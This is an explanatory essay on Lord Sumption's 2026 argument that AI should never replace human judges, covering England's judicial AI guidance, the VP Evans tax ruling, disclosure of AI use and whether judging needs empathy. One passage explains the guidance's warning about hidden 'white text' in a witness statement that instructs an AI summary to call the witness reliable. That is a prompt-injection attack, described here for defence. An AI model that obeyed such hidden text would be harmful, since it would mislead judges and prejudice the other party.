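# Lord Sumption's argument that AI should never replace human judges

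## What did Lord Sumption say, and in what setting?

In June 2026 Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argued in *The Daily Telegraph* that artificial intelligence can help judges manage information but should never take over judging. He objects to machine-made decisions, in which an AI system rules with no human deciding the case. He is more willing to accept machine-assisted decisions, in which a human judge rules but uses AI for part of the work, though only under certain conditions. This account of his article relies on Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, a report of 10 June 2026 that quotes him on each of his main points.

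Jonathan Sumption taught medieval history at Magdalen College, Oxford, in the early 1970s before becoming a barrister in 1975. He became one of the best-known commercial barristers in England and, alongside his practice, wrote a five-volume history of the Hundred Years War, which he finished in 2023. He joined the Supreme Court in January 2012 straight from the bar, whereas nearly all justices have first been full-time judges in a lower court. He retired in December 2018. In his 2019 Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series of radio talks, he argued that courts had taken over questions that belong to politics.

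The *Telegraph* article puts feeling and moral response near the centre of judging, which may seem surprising given Sumption's career. The Supreme Court hears appeals on points of law and does not normally hear witnesses, so apart from some part-time sittings in other courts, he spent his years as a judge on documents and legal argument. In his Reith Lectures, he also warned against judges substituting their own values for Parliament's.

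### The claims in the article

Sumption begins with a concession, writing that AI can be invaluable in helping judges work through vast quantities of material, particularly in complex fraud cases. A single fraud trial may involve years of emails, bank records and company accounts. But he thinks AI's usefulness makes its dangers easy to overlook.

The main danger Sumption sees concerns empathy. "Artificial intelligence is not human intelligence", he writes. He counts the ability to empathise with people, including their failings and follies, among a judge's most important qualities, and he thinks AI lacks it. He also argues that "What judges do cannot be reduced to mere analytical logic", since "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important". His argument needs both claims, because a machine would not need empathy if judging were pure deduction. Even if judging does call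 for a moral response, the argument still depends on machines being unable to supply one or a good enough substitute.

From this he draws a working rule that judges who do use AI must check its output for accuracy and also for "nuance, context and moral sensitivity". The second check is much harder. Suppose a judge about to sentence a burglar reads an AI summary of the file. Every date and previous conviction may be right, but the summary might give only half a line to the fact that the defendant was nursing a dying parent, when the probation officer wrote a page about it. Checking the summary for false statements would not reveal the problem. The judge would have to know the original papers to notice what was missing, and the summary was supposed to save the work of reading them.

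Sumption doubts that AI will transform the administration of justice and suggests that ministers may be "disappointed" by the size of the efficiency gains. He gives no figure, but his forecast is about hours and waiting times, so court statistics can eventually show whether he is right.

He gives more weight to public confidence. He argues that people will not accept adverse decisions that "seem to come from a machine" as readily as they accept them from a human being. This is a comparison, so it is consistent with many people putting up with a machine's ruling. It also concerns how a decision seems, so a human judge's ruling could be less readily accepted if it read as though a computer had produced it.

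Finally, Sumption insists that courts must be transparent about any use of AI. This is in slight tension with the claim about acceptance, because a court that says AI helped to prepare a ruling may make the ruling seem to come from a machine. A court that doesn't disclose its use of AI avoids this problem only until someone discovers it. Sumption's two claims can both be right, but in that case transparency may make people less willing to accept a ruling.

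Sumption ends by calling judging "an inherently human business", and he says a judge's work "can never be impersonal". Most of his reasons are too weak to support "never". Public attitudes to machines may change, and efficiency gains may turn out larger than he expects, so arguments based on these justify only "not yet". Only the claim that judging by its nature needs a human response could rule out machine judges permanently.

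### What a judge does

In a small civil case, a builder might sue a homeowner for an unpaid bill of £20,000, and the homeowner might reply that the new roof leaks. The judge first has to find the facts, including what the two agreed, what the builder did, and whose account of a conversation on the doorstep is more believable. Then the judge applies contract law to those facts, which may largely settle who owes what. The judge has discretion over other matters, such as who should pay the legal costs and how long the loser should have to find the money. Discretion is the power to choose among several lawful outcomes after weighing the circumstances. Finally, the judge gives reasons, so that the losing side can see why it lost and a higher court can look for mistakes.

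A judge has the most room for what Sumption calls "impression" and "moral and emotional response" when finding facts or exercising discretion, and much less when a statute sets a time limit that the claimant has plainly missed.

Judges' work also has external limits, which Dame Victoria Sharp, then president of the King's Bench Division of the High Court, described in *Without fear or favour* (2026), a lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. Judges decide cases on the law and the evidence presented in court, whatever interest groups say. They do so in public, and appeal courts can correct their errors. However, appeals eventually run out. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026) that a government may use AI to calculate someone's pension, but a final judicial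 decision is that person's last chance to challenge the result.

How much of this a judge does depends on the court. Criminal courts try people whom the state accuses of offences. Nearly all criminal cases start in the magistrates' courts, where lay magistrates or a single district judge deal with the less serious ones. More serious cases go to the Crown Court. If the defendant pleads not guilty, a jury decides whether the prosecution has made it sure that the defendant is guilty. The judge rules on the law, decides what evidence the jury may hear and passes sentence after a conviction. Civil courts settle disputes between people, companies and public bodies about matters such as debts, injuries and contracts. A judge usually sits alone, decides both the facts and the law, and needs to decide only which account is more likely than not to be true.

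Tribunals are more specialised and less formal than courts. They deal with matters such as immigration, welfare benefits, tax and employment, and much of their work is hearing challenges to government departments' decisions. The tribunal judge may sit with an expert, such as a doctor in a disability case. Many of the people who appear are litigants in person, meaning they conduct their case without a lawyer.

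"Replacing the judge" would mean different things in different courts. In a contested Crown Court trial, a machine would take over the rulings and the sentence, but the jury would still decide the verdict. That division looks set to last, because ministers announced in the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026) that they would drop their proposals to limit jury trials. In a civil court or a tribunal, the machine would decide everything.

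### How a language model produces text

The AI tools that can summarise a case file or draft a paragraph are language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in response to requests. The model splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic then combine the lists, so that "bench" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about a court and in one about a park. The model uses the results to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. In a made-up example, after the words "The appeal is", "dismissed" might get 60 per cent and "allowed" 30. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers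 inside the model. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of existing text, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and slightly adjusts those numbers to make the real one likelier, repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass some automatic check. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and can look things up in a database or on the web.

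Sharp gave her own version of this account in a lecture at Inner Temple, one of the societies to which barristers belong. According to the legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg in *Intelligence v Independence*, she concluded that such models "do not reason as lawyers or judges reason". She is surely right that no judge works by calculating probabilities for the next word, but only tests on actual cases can show how often that calculation produces sound legal answers.

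The mechanism does explain why a model can produce a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. A likely sentence need not be true, and the false ones are as fluent as the rest. In law, the typical example is a court case that does not exist. Nation.Cymru's *AI court errors would be ‘too much for society to comprehend’* describes another example, from a report that a British police force prepared before a football match at Aston Villa in November 2025. The report mentioned an earlier game between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. The game was a hallucination by Microsoft's Copilot, and a review found that it had helped police to justify banning the Maccabi fans.

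### The announcement of 9 June 2026

The day before Scottish Legal News reported Sumption's article, David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, justice secretary and lord chancellor, announced a set of AI projects for the justice system at London Tech Week. A plan for "AI legal assistants" in the Crown Court drew the most attention. According to the government's press release, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, AI developers and legal experts would build them together to help legal professionals and staff with routine casework, including research and case analysis. Scottish Legal News reported in *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases* that officials described them as digital paralegals that would summarise documents, look up precedents and manage case files. Ministers hoped to save thousands of hours of preparation and reduce the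 backlog of unfinished cases, which in the Crown Court had reached a record 80,203 by the end of December 2025, according to the Law Gazette, the solicitors' trade journal.

A second tool was to help judges with listing, which means deciding when and where cases are heard. It would pick out cases that are ready for trial and group similar hearings together. Listing is a judicial responsibility in England and Wales, so the tool would help with a decision that judges make, but not with verdicts or sentences. Lammy also announced that every probation officer now had Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes conversations with offenders, and that judges in the immigration and asylum tribunals were trying out a similar tool for their notes.

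New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) reported that the assistants were "yet to be developed", although its headline suggested they were closer to use. The ministry had promised to build them and test them in "highly controlled environments" before considering any use in court. It gave no rollout date and named no partners.

No one proposed that a machine should decide cases. The ministry stressed that AI would play no part in judicial decisions, and Lammy repeated the point in person. He told his audience, in remarks reported by the Law Gazette, that the plan was about "augmentation" and that "you cannot replace the judiciary". He added that "we are not in a place where we want AI agents adjudicating". Taken by itself, that remark describes the present and leaves open a future that Sumption's "never" rules out. Lammy also said that the consequences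 of error in criminal justice would be too much for any society to comprehend, so the government had to pilot and test first.

None of Sumption's quoted words mention Lammy or the Crown Court plans, so it is unclear whether his article was a reply to them. The dates and his remark about disappointed ministers are consistent with a reply, but the fact that both events happened in the same week does not show that one caused the other.

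The two men disagree less than the headlines suggest. Both want a human being to decide the case, and both see a use for AI in preparing it. They disagree about how much AI will help with that preparation, and Sumption asks for checks on moral sensitivity as well as accuracy, which the ministry's announcement did not mention. His central warning was about something the government had expressly ruled out. The parts of the article that bear on actual policy are the less quotable ones about checking, openness and modest expectations.

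Lammy lost his cabinet post before the project was finished, when Andy Burnham formed a new government in July 2026 (Bell-Cross, 2026, *Sir Keir Starmer’s attorney general Lord Hermer out*). By October, Alex Norris was lord chancellor. The position on who decides cases has not changed. On 9 October the judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, under which courts will adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making".

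## What do judges in England and Wales already use AI for?

Every judge in England and Wales can now use a language model at work, through a secure version of Microsoft Copilot. Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, described this system and a second secure one in an April 2026 speech, according to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). The second grew out of in-house work by the Ministry of Justice and HM Courts and Tribunals Service, the agency that runs the courts. The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, told Parliament in a written answer, *Courts* (2025), that Copilot had gone through a data protection assessment for judicial use.

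Lord Briggs, a serving Supreme Court justice, told an Oxford conference in May 2026 that the civil courts relied on human beings to manage and decide cases, with "almost none" of the help coming from AI, though he thought that might be about to change. The Supreme Court published his lecture as *AI and Civil Justice* (2026). Much of the evidence of actual use comes from ministers and from Birss, who has described his own habits in some detail. Birss is an AI enthusiast, so his habits may not be typical.

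### From the court record to the draft judgment

Transcription is the use furthest from the decision, because the software turns speech into text and the judge still works out what the words prove. In February 2026 Lammy said that the government was testing it in courts and tribunals, using technology that had already transcribed more than 150,000 probation meetings, according to Q Radio's *Magistrates and judges to use more AI, says Lammy*. By September Sackman had told City lawyers that the ministry was "adopting" transcription and case summarisation tools for judges, as Rose reported in *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* (2026). She did not say how many courts had them, and a month later the judiciary still described transcription as something it had examined in pilots.

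Scheduling affects when a judge decides a case, and sometimes which judge does. Lammy announced in February 2026 that the courts service would pilot J-AI, a listing assistant that flags cases needing court action before they can proceed and helps judges schedule them. Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI* reported that J-AI builds on technology the NHS uses to cut waiting times. It would replace local listing that Lammy said ran on "basic spreadsheets". He promised a national roll-out if the pilot succeeded. The listing tool in the June 2026 announcement would do much the same job.

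Judges' clearest routine use of AI is for office work. Birss finds old emails and files with a form of Copilot available to "leadership judges", who also run part of the court system. He said he no longer needs word searches, according to Legal Futures' *AI helping judges avoid jigsaw identification and inconsistencies*.

Summaries bear more directly on a judge's decision because they affect what the judge notices. Judges may already use Copilot to summarise documents, and at least one has said in a published decision that he did. The judiciary has also piloted AI for summarising, building chronologies and analysing documents. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired Court of Appeal judge, reviewed the criminal courts for the government and proposed going further. He suggested that courts could rely on AI summaries of witness statements when making case management decisions, according to AJ Bell's *UK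 Justice Secretary David Lammy to push for more use of AI*. These decisions cover matters such as timetables and which documents the parties must exchange. A judge who relied on the summary alone would break the judiciary's current guidance, which requires judges to read the documents themselves.

The ministry's June 2026 plan included a trial of AI for legal research in the Crown Court, although the judiciary's guidance lists this use as "not recommended". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the judiciary's objection is to chatbots that do not draw on authoritative sources. A purpose-built tool could search a proper collection of judgments, though the ministry would have to build one that judges can trust.

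The trial of AI for judges' notes in the immigration and asylum tribunals matters because an asylum appeal often depends on whether the tribunal believes the appellant's story, and the judge may go back to those notes weeks later to decide.

Judges also use AI after they have reached a decision. Birss gives his finished judgments to Copilot and asks it to find any internal inconsistencies. According to Rozenberg's *Judging AI*, Birss called the results "remarkably effective", though he does not always agree with them. Judges also use AI to anonymise judgments, particularly in family cases. The judge writes the judgment as normal, and the software suggests what to take out, which the judge can accept or ignore. Some judges told Birss that it had caught combinations of details they might have missed. For instance, a father's job, a village and a child's rare illness might each be harmless alone,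 but neighbours could identify the family from all three.

Of the ways judges use AI, drafting is the closest to judging itself. In 2023 Birss became the first UK judge to admit using ChatGPT to write part of a judgment, according to New Law Journal's *AI enthusiast Birss at the helm* (2025). In May 2026 he said he knew of no judge who used AI to write whole judgments, Law360 reported in *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). He is better placed than most to know, but a judge who did this would have had no general duty to tell him or anyone else. The judiciary has tested AI for "writing in accessible language", a kind of drafting, but has announced no plan for AI to write rulings.

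### The guidance of October 2025

The rules for individual judges are in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which replaced versions from December 2023 and April 2025. It applies to judges in all courts and tribunals in England and Wales, and to their clerks, assistants and other support staff.

The guidance lists three kinds of potentially useful task: summarising large bodies of text, suggesting topics for a presentation, and administrative work such as emails, memoranda and records of meetings. It advises against using AI for legal research or legal analysis. The judiciary considers chatbots a poor way to find information that judges cannot verify, though they may remind judges of material they would recognise as correct. Their answers on the law may also draw heavily on American and out-of-date sources. The guidance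 advises against using them for analysis because public chatbots do not reason convincingly. That judgement is about the chatbots of 2025 and is likely to become outdated sooner than the rest of the document.

Neither list includes drafting judgments, so judges have no direct guidance on using Copilot for a first draft. However, a draft that contained legal reasoning would conflict with the advice against using AI for legal analysis.

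Under the judiciary's guidance, judges must not type anything into a public chatbot that is not already public, and should treat whatever they do type as published to all the world. They should use work devices, switch off the chat history where they can, and report any leak. The judiciary says this is because public chatbots remember every question and can use the information to answer other people. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* printed a reader's challenge to that claim, obtained by asking Claude. Claude answered that the main chatbots keep conversations separate and do not train on them by default. The blog's author could not tell whether this was right without asking another chatbot. The judiciary's description is too sweeping, since a model does not normally look through other users' conversations before it answers. But the practical advice is still sound,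 because companies can use conversations as training data, and the guidance itself tells users of ChatGPT and Gemini how to prevent this.

Judges must check the accuracy of anything an AI tool gives them before they rely on it, and must "always read the underlying documents". Reading them would alert the judge to the burglar's dying parent, but it also limits how much time a summary can save.

Reading the original documents can also help a judge notice when hidden text has distorted an AI summary. The guidance warns of "white text", writing in the same colour as the page, which a computer can read but a person cannot. A dishonest litigant could use it in a witness statement to instruct the software to describe the witness as reliable. The judge would not see the instruction, but might notice that the summary was more favourable to the witness than the statement justified.

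Judges are personally responsible for everything produced in their name. In May 2026, Birss called it "obviously ridiculous" for a judge to blame AI for citing a case that does not exist. The guidance sets no penalty for a judge who ignores it.

### The position statement of October 2026

The guidance is for judges using AI in their own work, while the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary wrote the position statement of 9 October 2026 for the senior judges and officials who choose, test and introduce the tools. Its stated purpose is to make sure that AI supports the administration of justice, safeguards judicial independence and maintains public confidence. Birss issued it a month before he was due to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls.

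Its main rule is that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion, as Scottish Legal News reported. A tool that scored witnesses for honesty would probably break this rule even if a human judge signed the judgment, but a tool that put the same witnesses' statements in date order would not.

The responsible judge must review, verify and approve "every AI output used in judicial work" and remains fully accountable, according to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK, meet business standards of data protection and have web access switched off. These limits are stricter than the 2025 guidance, which discouraged some uses of public chatbots without banning them. A steering group under the lead AI judge will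 assess the legal, ethical and security problems of each new product or use before it goes ahead. The Judicial College, which trains judges, will provide courses and practical help.

Most of this would satisfy Sumption. In June he had asked for human decisions, checks on AI material and openness about its use, and four months later the judiciary committed itself to some version of each. But he wanted judges to check for nuance, context and moral sensitivity, while the judiciary's statement requires them to "review, verify and approve". A conscientious judge would probably treat these as the same thing, but a busy one could verify every date in a summary and think that was enough. The statement also opens by calling AI's implications for justice "potentially transformative", the kind of claim Sumption doubted. And because the judiciary will keep its approach under review as the technology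 develops, its rule against replacing judges is firm policy for now but not permanent, unlike Sumption's "never".

### Judge McNall's decision in VP Evans v HMRC

The best public account of a judge in England and Wales using AI on a real case is a few paragraphs at the end of a tax ruling, *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). Judge Christopher McNall issued it on 22 August 2025 in the tax chamber of the First-tier Tribunal, where taxpayers challenge decisions by HMRC, the UK's tax authority. The eleven appeals concerned capital gains tax on trusts that had spent part of a year resident in the UK and the rest in New Zealand or Mauritius. About £15 million was at stake.

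The taxpayers had asked McNall to make HMRC hand over more documents, and he did not have to decide who owed the tax. He found some substance in their complaint that HMRC had searched its files inadequately, noting that the taxpayers had eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list. He ordered another search but refused to make HMRC produce its internal papers or its correspondence with foreign tax authorities.

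In paragraph 42, he wrote, "I have used AI in the production of this decision." He had used Copilot Chat "principally" to summarise the documents, and not for legal research. He used it on the judiciary's private platform, as the guidance then in force required.

He thought the task suited AI because it was a self-contained procedural question that he could decide on paper. Everything the parties wanted to say was in their written submissions. He heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. These limits fit Sumption's argument quite well, because they keep AI away from cases where a judge forms an impression of a person.

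McNall treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate, but he did not describe how he checked them. The parties had exchanged five sets of submissions between September 2024 and July 2025, which one judge can read in full, including the enclosures, alongside a summary. The same check would take far more work in the complex fraud cases where Sumption thinks AI would be most useful.

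McNall wrote that judges are not generally obliged to describe their preparatory work, but that it seemed appropriate to do so "in this case", the first in which he had "grasped the nettle" of using AI. He also explained his authority for using it. In 2024 the Senior President of Tribunals, who leads the tribunal judges, had told them to make full use of tools that help to produce decisions swiftly. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from McNall's tribunal, had endorsed that instruction in a case called *Medpro*, provided that a fair reading of a judge's decision makes clear that the judge exercised independent judgment. McNall addressed that condition by stating that his name was at the end of the decision, that he was responsible for the material, and that the weighing of the arguments had been "entirely mine".

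Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* described this as apparently the first published UK decision of its kind. The headline goes further than McNall's own account, which describes summaries rather than a draft ruling. However, his phrase "first-draft" leaves open whether some of Copilot's wording remained in the decision. He did not publish the summaries, so readers have only his account of how he used them.

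### Must a judge disclose the use of AI?

Under the present rules, judges do not have to tell the parties when they use AI. The October 2025 guidance keeps the principle McNall relied on, that judges generally need not describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. The position statement lists transparency as one way to maintain public confidence, but neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports any duty to tell the parties in a particular case. The statement complements the guidance and does not replace it.

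When ministers call the judiciary's approach "transparent", as Baroness Levitt did in *Courts* (2025), another written answer to Parliament, they mean that the judiciary publishes its policies, so anyone can find out what judges may do with AI. But a litigant has no general right to be told whether the judge used AI on her own case. Published policies alone would do little to meet Sumption's demand for transparency.

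Some other people in court face stricter rules on AI than judges do. If a litigant in person seems to have used a chatbot, the guidance encourages the judge to ask about it and what checks the litigant made. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended that witnesses and experts should have to declare AI use in preparing their statements and reports. It makes sense to treat witnesses differently, because their statements are evidence and the court needs to know whose words it is reading. It is harder to explain why a judge may ask a litigant about checks when the litigant has no right to ask the judge the same thing. Lawyers are in much the same position as judges. Under the guidance, they need not mention using AI if they use it responsibly, though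 this depends on the context.

After the *VP Evans* decision, the barrister Brendan McGurk KC argued in *Use of AI in the Tribunal* (2025) that it is "right and proper" for courts to indicate where they have used AI and for what. He also expected openness about uncontroversial uses to make AI seem normal in court and so lead to more ambitious uses, which Sumption might see as a reason for worry. Briggs wanted "complete transparency" because people expect a human judge to decide their case, and what happens behind the scenes should keep matching that expectation. Disclosure also helps with appeals, because when a summary leaves out a crucial letter and the judge misses it, the losing side is more likely to find the mistake if it knows there was a summary.

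One argument against requiring judges to disclose their use of AI is that they have always had help they don't itemise. Birss pointed out that clerks and judicial assistants can check a judgment much as Copilot does, and nobody expects a judgment to list their suggestions. The law already requires judges to give reasons, and a higher court can test those reasons however the judge prepared them. A duty covering any use of AI would also include search engines and predictive text, which the guidance counts as everyday AI. Judges would soon add a standard sentence to every ruling that readers would learn to skip.

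Disclosing a judge's use of AI could also start new disputes. McGurk foresaw litigants claiming a right to see the AI's summary and to learn how the judge had checked it. In a case like *VP Evans*, which was already about who must hand over documents, the parties could end up arguing over whether the tribunal must hand over its own documents too.

The comparison with human assistants is the strongest of these objections, but it is more convincing for proofreading than for drafting. Briggs asked whether judges who routinely use AI to help draft judgments should have to disclose it. He also asked whether they should use it only to check their own drafts, as Birss does, or could have it write a first draft for them to amend or approve. He left both questions open. They are connected, because the more of the reasoning AI supplies, the less the parties can infer from a judge's signature about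 whose reasoning it is.

A duty to disclose only AI output that fed into the findings or the reasons would avoid most of the objections. It would cover McNall's summaries but not Birss's searches through old emails. McNall's disclosure in *VP Evans* took eight short paragraphs, which suggests that complying need not be a burden. Litigants would still depend on the judge's own account. Brazil's rules address that problem by requiring the court's internal system to record that a judge used AI, though judges may choose whether to mention it in a written decision.

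## Does judging need empathy and moral response?

A reader can accept Sumption's claim that judging is more than logic and still reject his claim that it needs human feeling. Recognising a friend's face is also more than logic, since nobody can write out the rules people use to do it, but phones can recognise faces without feeling anything.

Judges have long accepted that judging takes more than logic. In *The Judge as Law Maker* (1971), Lord Reid, one of the leading British judges of the last century, rejected the idea that judging is mechanical, according to an article on the official-news site Wired-Gov. More recently, one of twelve British judges interviewed by researchers about AI described the skill as seeing that "logic is taking you in a direction that you shouldn't be going", according to Village Magazine.

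The limits of logic might have been reason enough to exclude the AI of the 1980s from judging. Programmers then wrote out rules for the computer to follow, and St George's House's *The 2023 Elson Ethics Lecture* (2023) describes how that approach failed because it was too rigid for ambiguous tasks such as translation. Machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from examples, then replaced it. Language models are one result, and they handle ambiguity every time they answer a badly worded question. Sumption therefore can no longer rely on the limits of logic alone and needs the claim about feeling.

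Other senior judges make that claim too. Malaysia's chief justice, Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh, told a conference that AI has no place on the bench because it cannot replicate conscience, compassion and moral judgement, according to The Star's *CJ* (2026). India's chief justice, Surya Kant, stressed empathy and ethical reasoning at the Oxford Union in June 2026, according to Telangana Today's *AI can't replace human judgment* (2026). Vos has argued in a speech, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *What a difference a year makes*, that even a machine with general intelligence may never fully mimic a human being's "emotion, idiosyncracy, empathy and insight". Litigants usually complain about idiosyncrasy, however, so it fits poorly with the other qualities he lists.

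### Where rules run out

The standard account of why rules leave some cases undecided comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a family car, but it is much less clear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car, and studying the word "vehicle" won't settle the question. Hart called this the open texture of rules. He thought lawmakers could never remove it, because they cannot foresee every case and have not decided what they would want in the cases they didn't foresee. He argued that the judge has to choose in those cases.

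Some legal terms are deliberately left open to interpretation. A driver must take "reasonable" care, and a family judge must put a child's welfare, or "best interests", first. Parliament could replace "reasonable" with a list of speeds, but forty miles an hour may be safe when a road is empty and reckless when children are coming out of a school on it.

Ronald Dworkin, the American who succeeded Hart in his Oxford chair, replied that the law includes principles as well as rules. His best-known example was *Riggs v Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. For Dworkin, that principle was already part of the law, so the judges had found the answer rather than made a fresh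 choice. He imagined an ideal judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and learning, who looks for the reading of the law that best fits past decisions and best justifies them morally. Dworkin believed that nearly every hard case has a right answer of this kind, even if real judges miss it.

If Hart is correct, someone has to make choices that the law leaves open, and people may reasonably want that someone to be human. If Dworkin is correct, the judge has to be good at moral reasoning. Neither view makes the judge's own feelings essential. Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, has superhuman patience and has read everything, so he lends little support to the claim that judges must be human.

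Judges have a good deal of discretion in sentencing. Sharp called it "an art, not a science" in the June 2026 lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. She explained that the Sentencing Council sets a range of sentences for many offences, and that a court must follow the guideline unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. The judge still chooses a point within the range. Peter Quinlan, Chief Justice of Western Australia, titled a 2023 speech "There is no single correct sentence", according to the list in the Supreme Court of Western Australia's *Speeches 2023 to Current*. That puts him nearer to Hart than to Dworkin. English guidelines also allow for mercy by listing care for a dependent relative among the reasons for a lighter sentence, which is why the burglar's dying parent mattered.

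Judges have no rule for deciding which of two witnesses is lying, and this is presumably what Sumption means by "impression". Impression is the weakest item on his list. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled some two hundred studies and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truth about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. English judges know about this research, and in a 2018 asylum appeal Lord Justice Leggatt warned that a witness's manner is usually an unreliable guide to honesty. Judges do better to compare the witness's story with the documents and with what the witness said earlier, and software can help with both comparisons.

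### A parent who wants to move abroad

A made-up case shows how rules, facts and evaluation fit together. Ella is nine and lives in Leeds with her mother, who comes from New Zealand. Her parents have separated. Her mother wants to take her to live in New Zealand, near the mother's family. Her father, who has Ella every other weekend and on Wednesdays, objects.

| What the judge has to settle | Kind of step |
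|---|---|
| Whether the mother may take Ella to live abroad without the father's agreement. She may not, unless the court gives permission. | Rule |
| What comes first. Under the Children Act 1989, it is Ella's welfare. | Rule |
| How much of Ella's life her father shares now | Fact |
| Whether the mother wants to go home for the reasons she gives, or mainly to get away from him | Fact, depending on whom the judge believes |
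| What Ella wants | Fact |
| How much a nine-year-old's wishes should count. The Act tells the judge to consider her age and understanding, but sets no figure. | Evaluation, guided by a rule |
| Whether the promised summer visits would really happen | Fact, but about the future |
| Whether it would be worse for Ella to lose ordinary weekends with her father or to live with a lonely and unhappy mother | Partly a forecast, partly evaluation |
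| Whether she should go | Evaluation |

The judge would spend little time on the rules and most of the hearing on facts, including guesses about the future, which judges have no special skill at making. Even if the judge knew for certain that Ella would go on loving her father but stop confiding in him, and that her mother would be much happier, the judge would still have to decide which mattered more for Ella. Two careful judges might disagree, and the Court of Appeal would often let either decision stand.

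This looks like Sumption's ideal example, but Vos has become less sure about such cases. In a May 2025 speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, he withdrew an earlier statement that people would never accept machines making emotional or empathetic decisions about their lives, calling it "perhaps too unequivocal". He accepted that some people might prefer a machine in order to "take the emotion out of" a child custody decision. Ella's father might be one of them if he suspected that the judge had warmed to her mother.

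### Recognising a feeling, sharing it and acting on it

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, distinguish several abilities covered by the word "empathy". Cognitive empathy means recognising what another person feels. Emotional empathy means feeling something similar oneself. Motivational empathy means wanting to make the other person's life better. Someone may have one without the others. For example, a good con man may recognise that someone is lonely without sharing the feeling or wanting to help.

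The judge in Ella's case needs to recognise feelings. The father may give stiff, rehearsed answers because he is terrified of losing his daughter, and a judge who mistook his fear for coldness would get an important fact wrong.

It is much less obvious that the judge needs to share the father's terror. The mother's dread of being stuck in Leeds may be just as real. A judge who felt both equally would be no closer to a decision, and one who felt the father's terror more strongly would have started to take his side.

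Acting on the feeling is harder to classify. The judge ought to care about Ella, but can't give both parents what they want and may have to make one of them miserable. The family can demand a decision that gives Ella's interests their proper weight. A machine might in principle produce such a decision without caring about anyone. Sumption could rightly answer that the weight would then come from the machine's training and not from any concern for Ella. But that objection is about who or what should decide, and doesn't show that the decision would be worse.

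Sumption could also argue that people recognise feelings partly by having had them, so a judge who had never been afraid would misread a frightened witness. This argument has some merit, but judges regularly deal with experiences they have not had, such as torture, destitution or, for male judges, childbirth. They learn about these from evidence, building on some pain or fear of their own. A language model has only what people have written about their pain and fear. Researchers can test whether that is enough to recognise feelings.

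At a London roundtable in July 2025, lawyers, judges and technologists discussed whether AI could or should learn judicial empathy. According to Whittaker, in *Law, Ethics and AI*, they agreed that AI cannot genuinely experience empathy, but thought it might get better at recognising and responding to human context. They still wanted to leave moral understanding, compassion and discretion to people.

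### How people rate AI's empathy

Psychologists have run many experiments on how empathetic AI's replies seem, and the AI does well. In four experiments, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, showed 556 people short descriptions of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from ChatGPT. In two of the experiments, the human replies came from volunteers on Toronto crisis lines, who are trained to comfort people. In the larger of those two, with 247 participants, the AI's replies scored 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' scored 3.47. The AI's lead was 0.83 when participants did not know who had written each reply and 0.38 when they did.

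Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested how labelling a reply as human or AI changes people's response to it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described emotional situations from their own lives and received replies all written by AI, some labelled as human. People rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They gave these replies lower ratings if they suspected that AI had helped. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports a distinction relevant to judging. The label made almost no difference when a reply concentrated on understanding the person's feelings, but it did matter when the reply claimed to share the feelings or to care.

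In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated one of these studies on a smaller scale, with a different model and 272 participants. The label's effect was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original, so it is probably not specific to one model.

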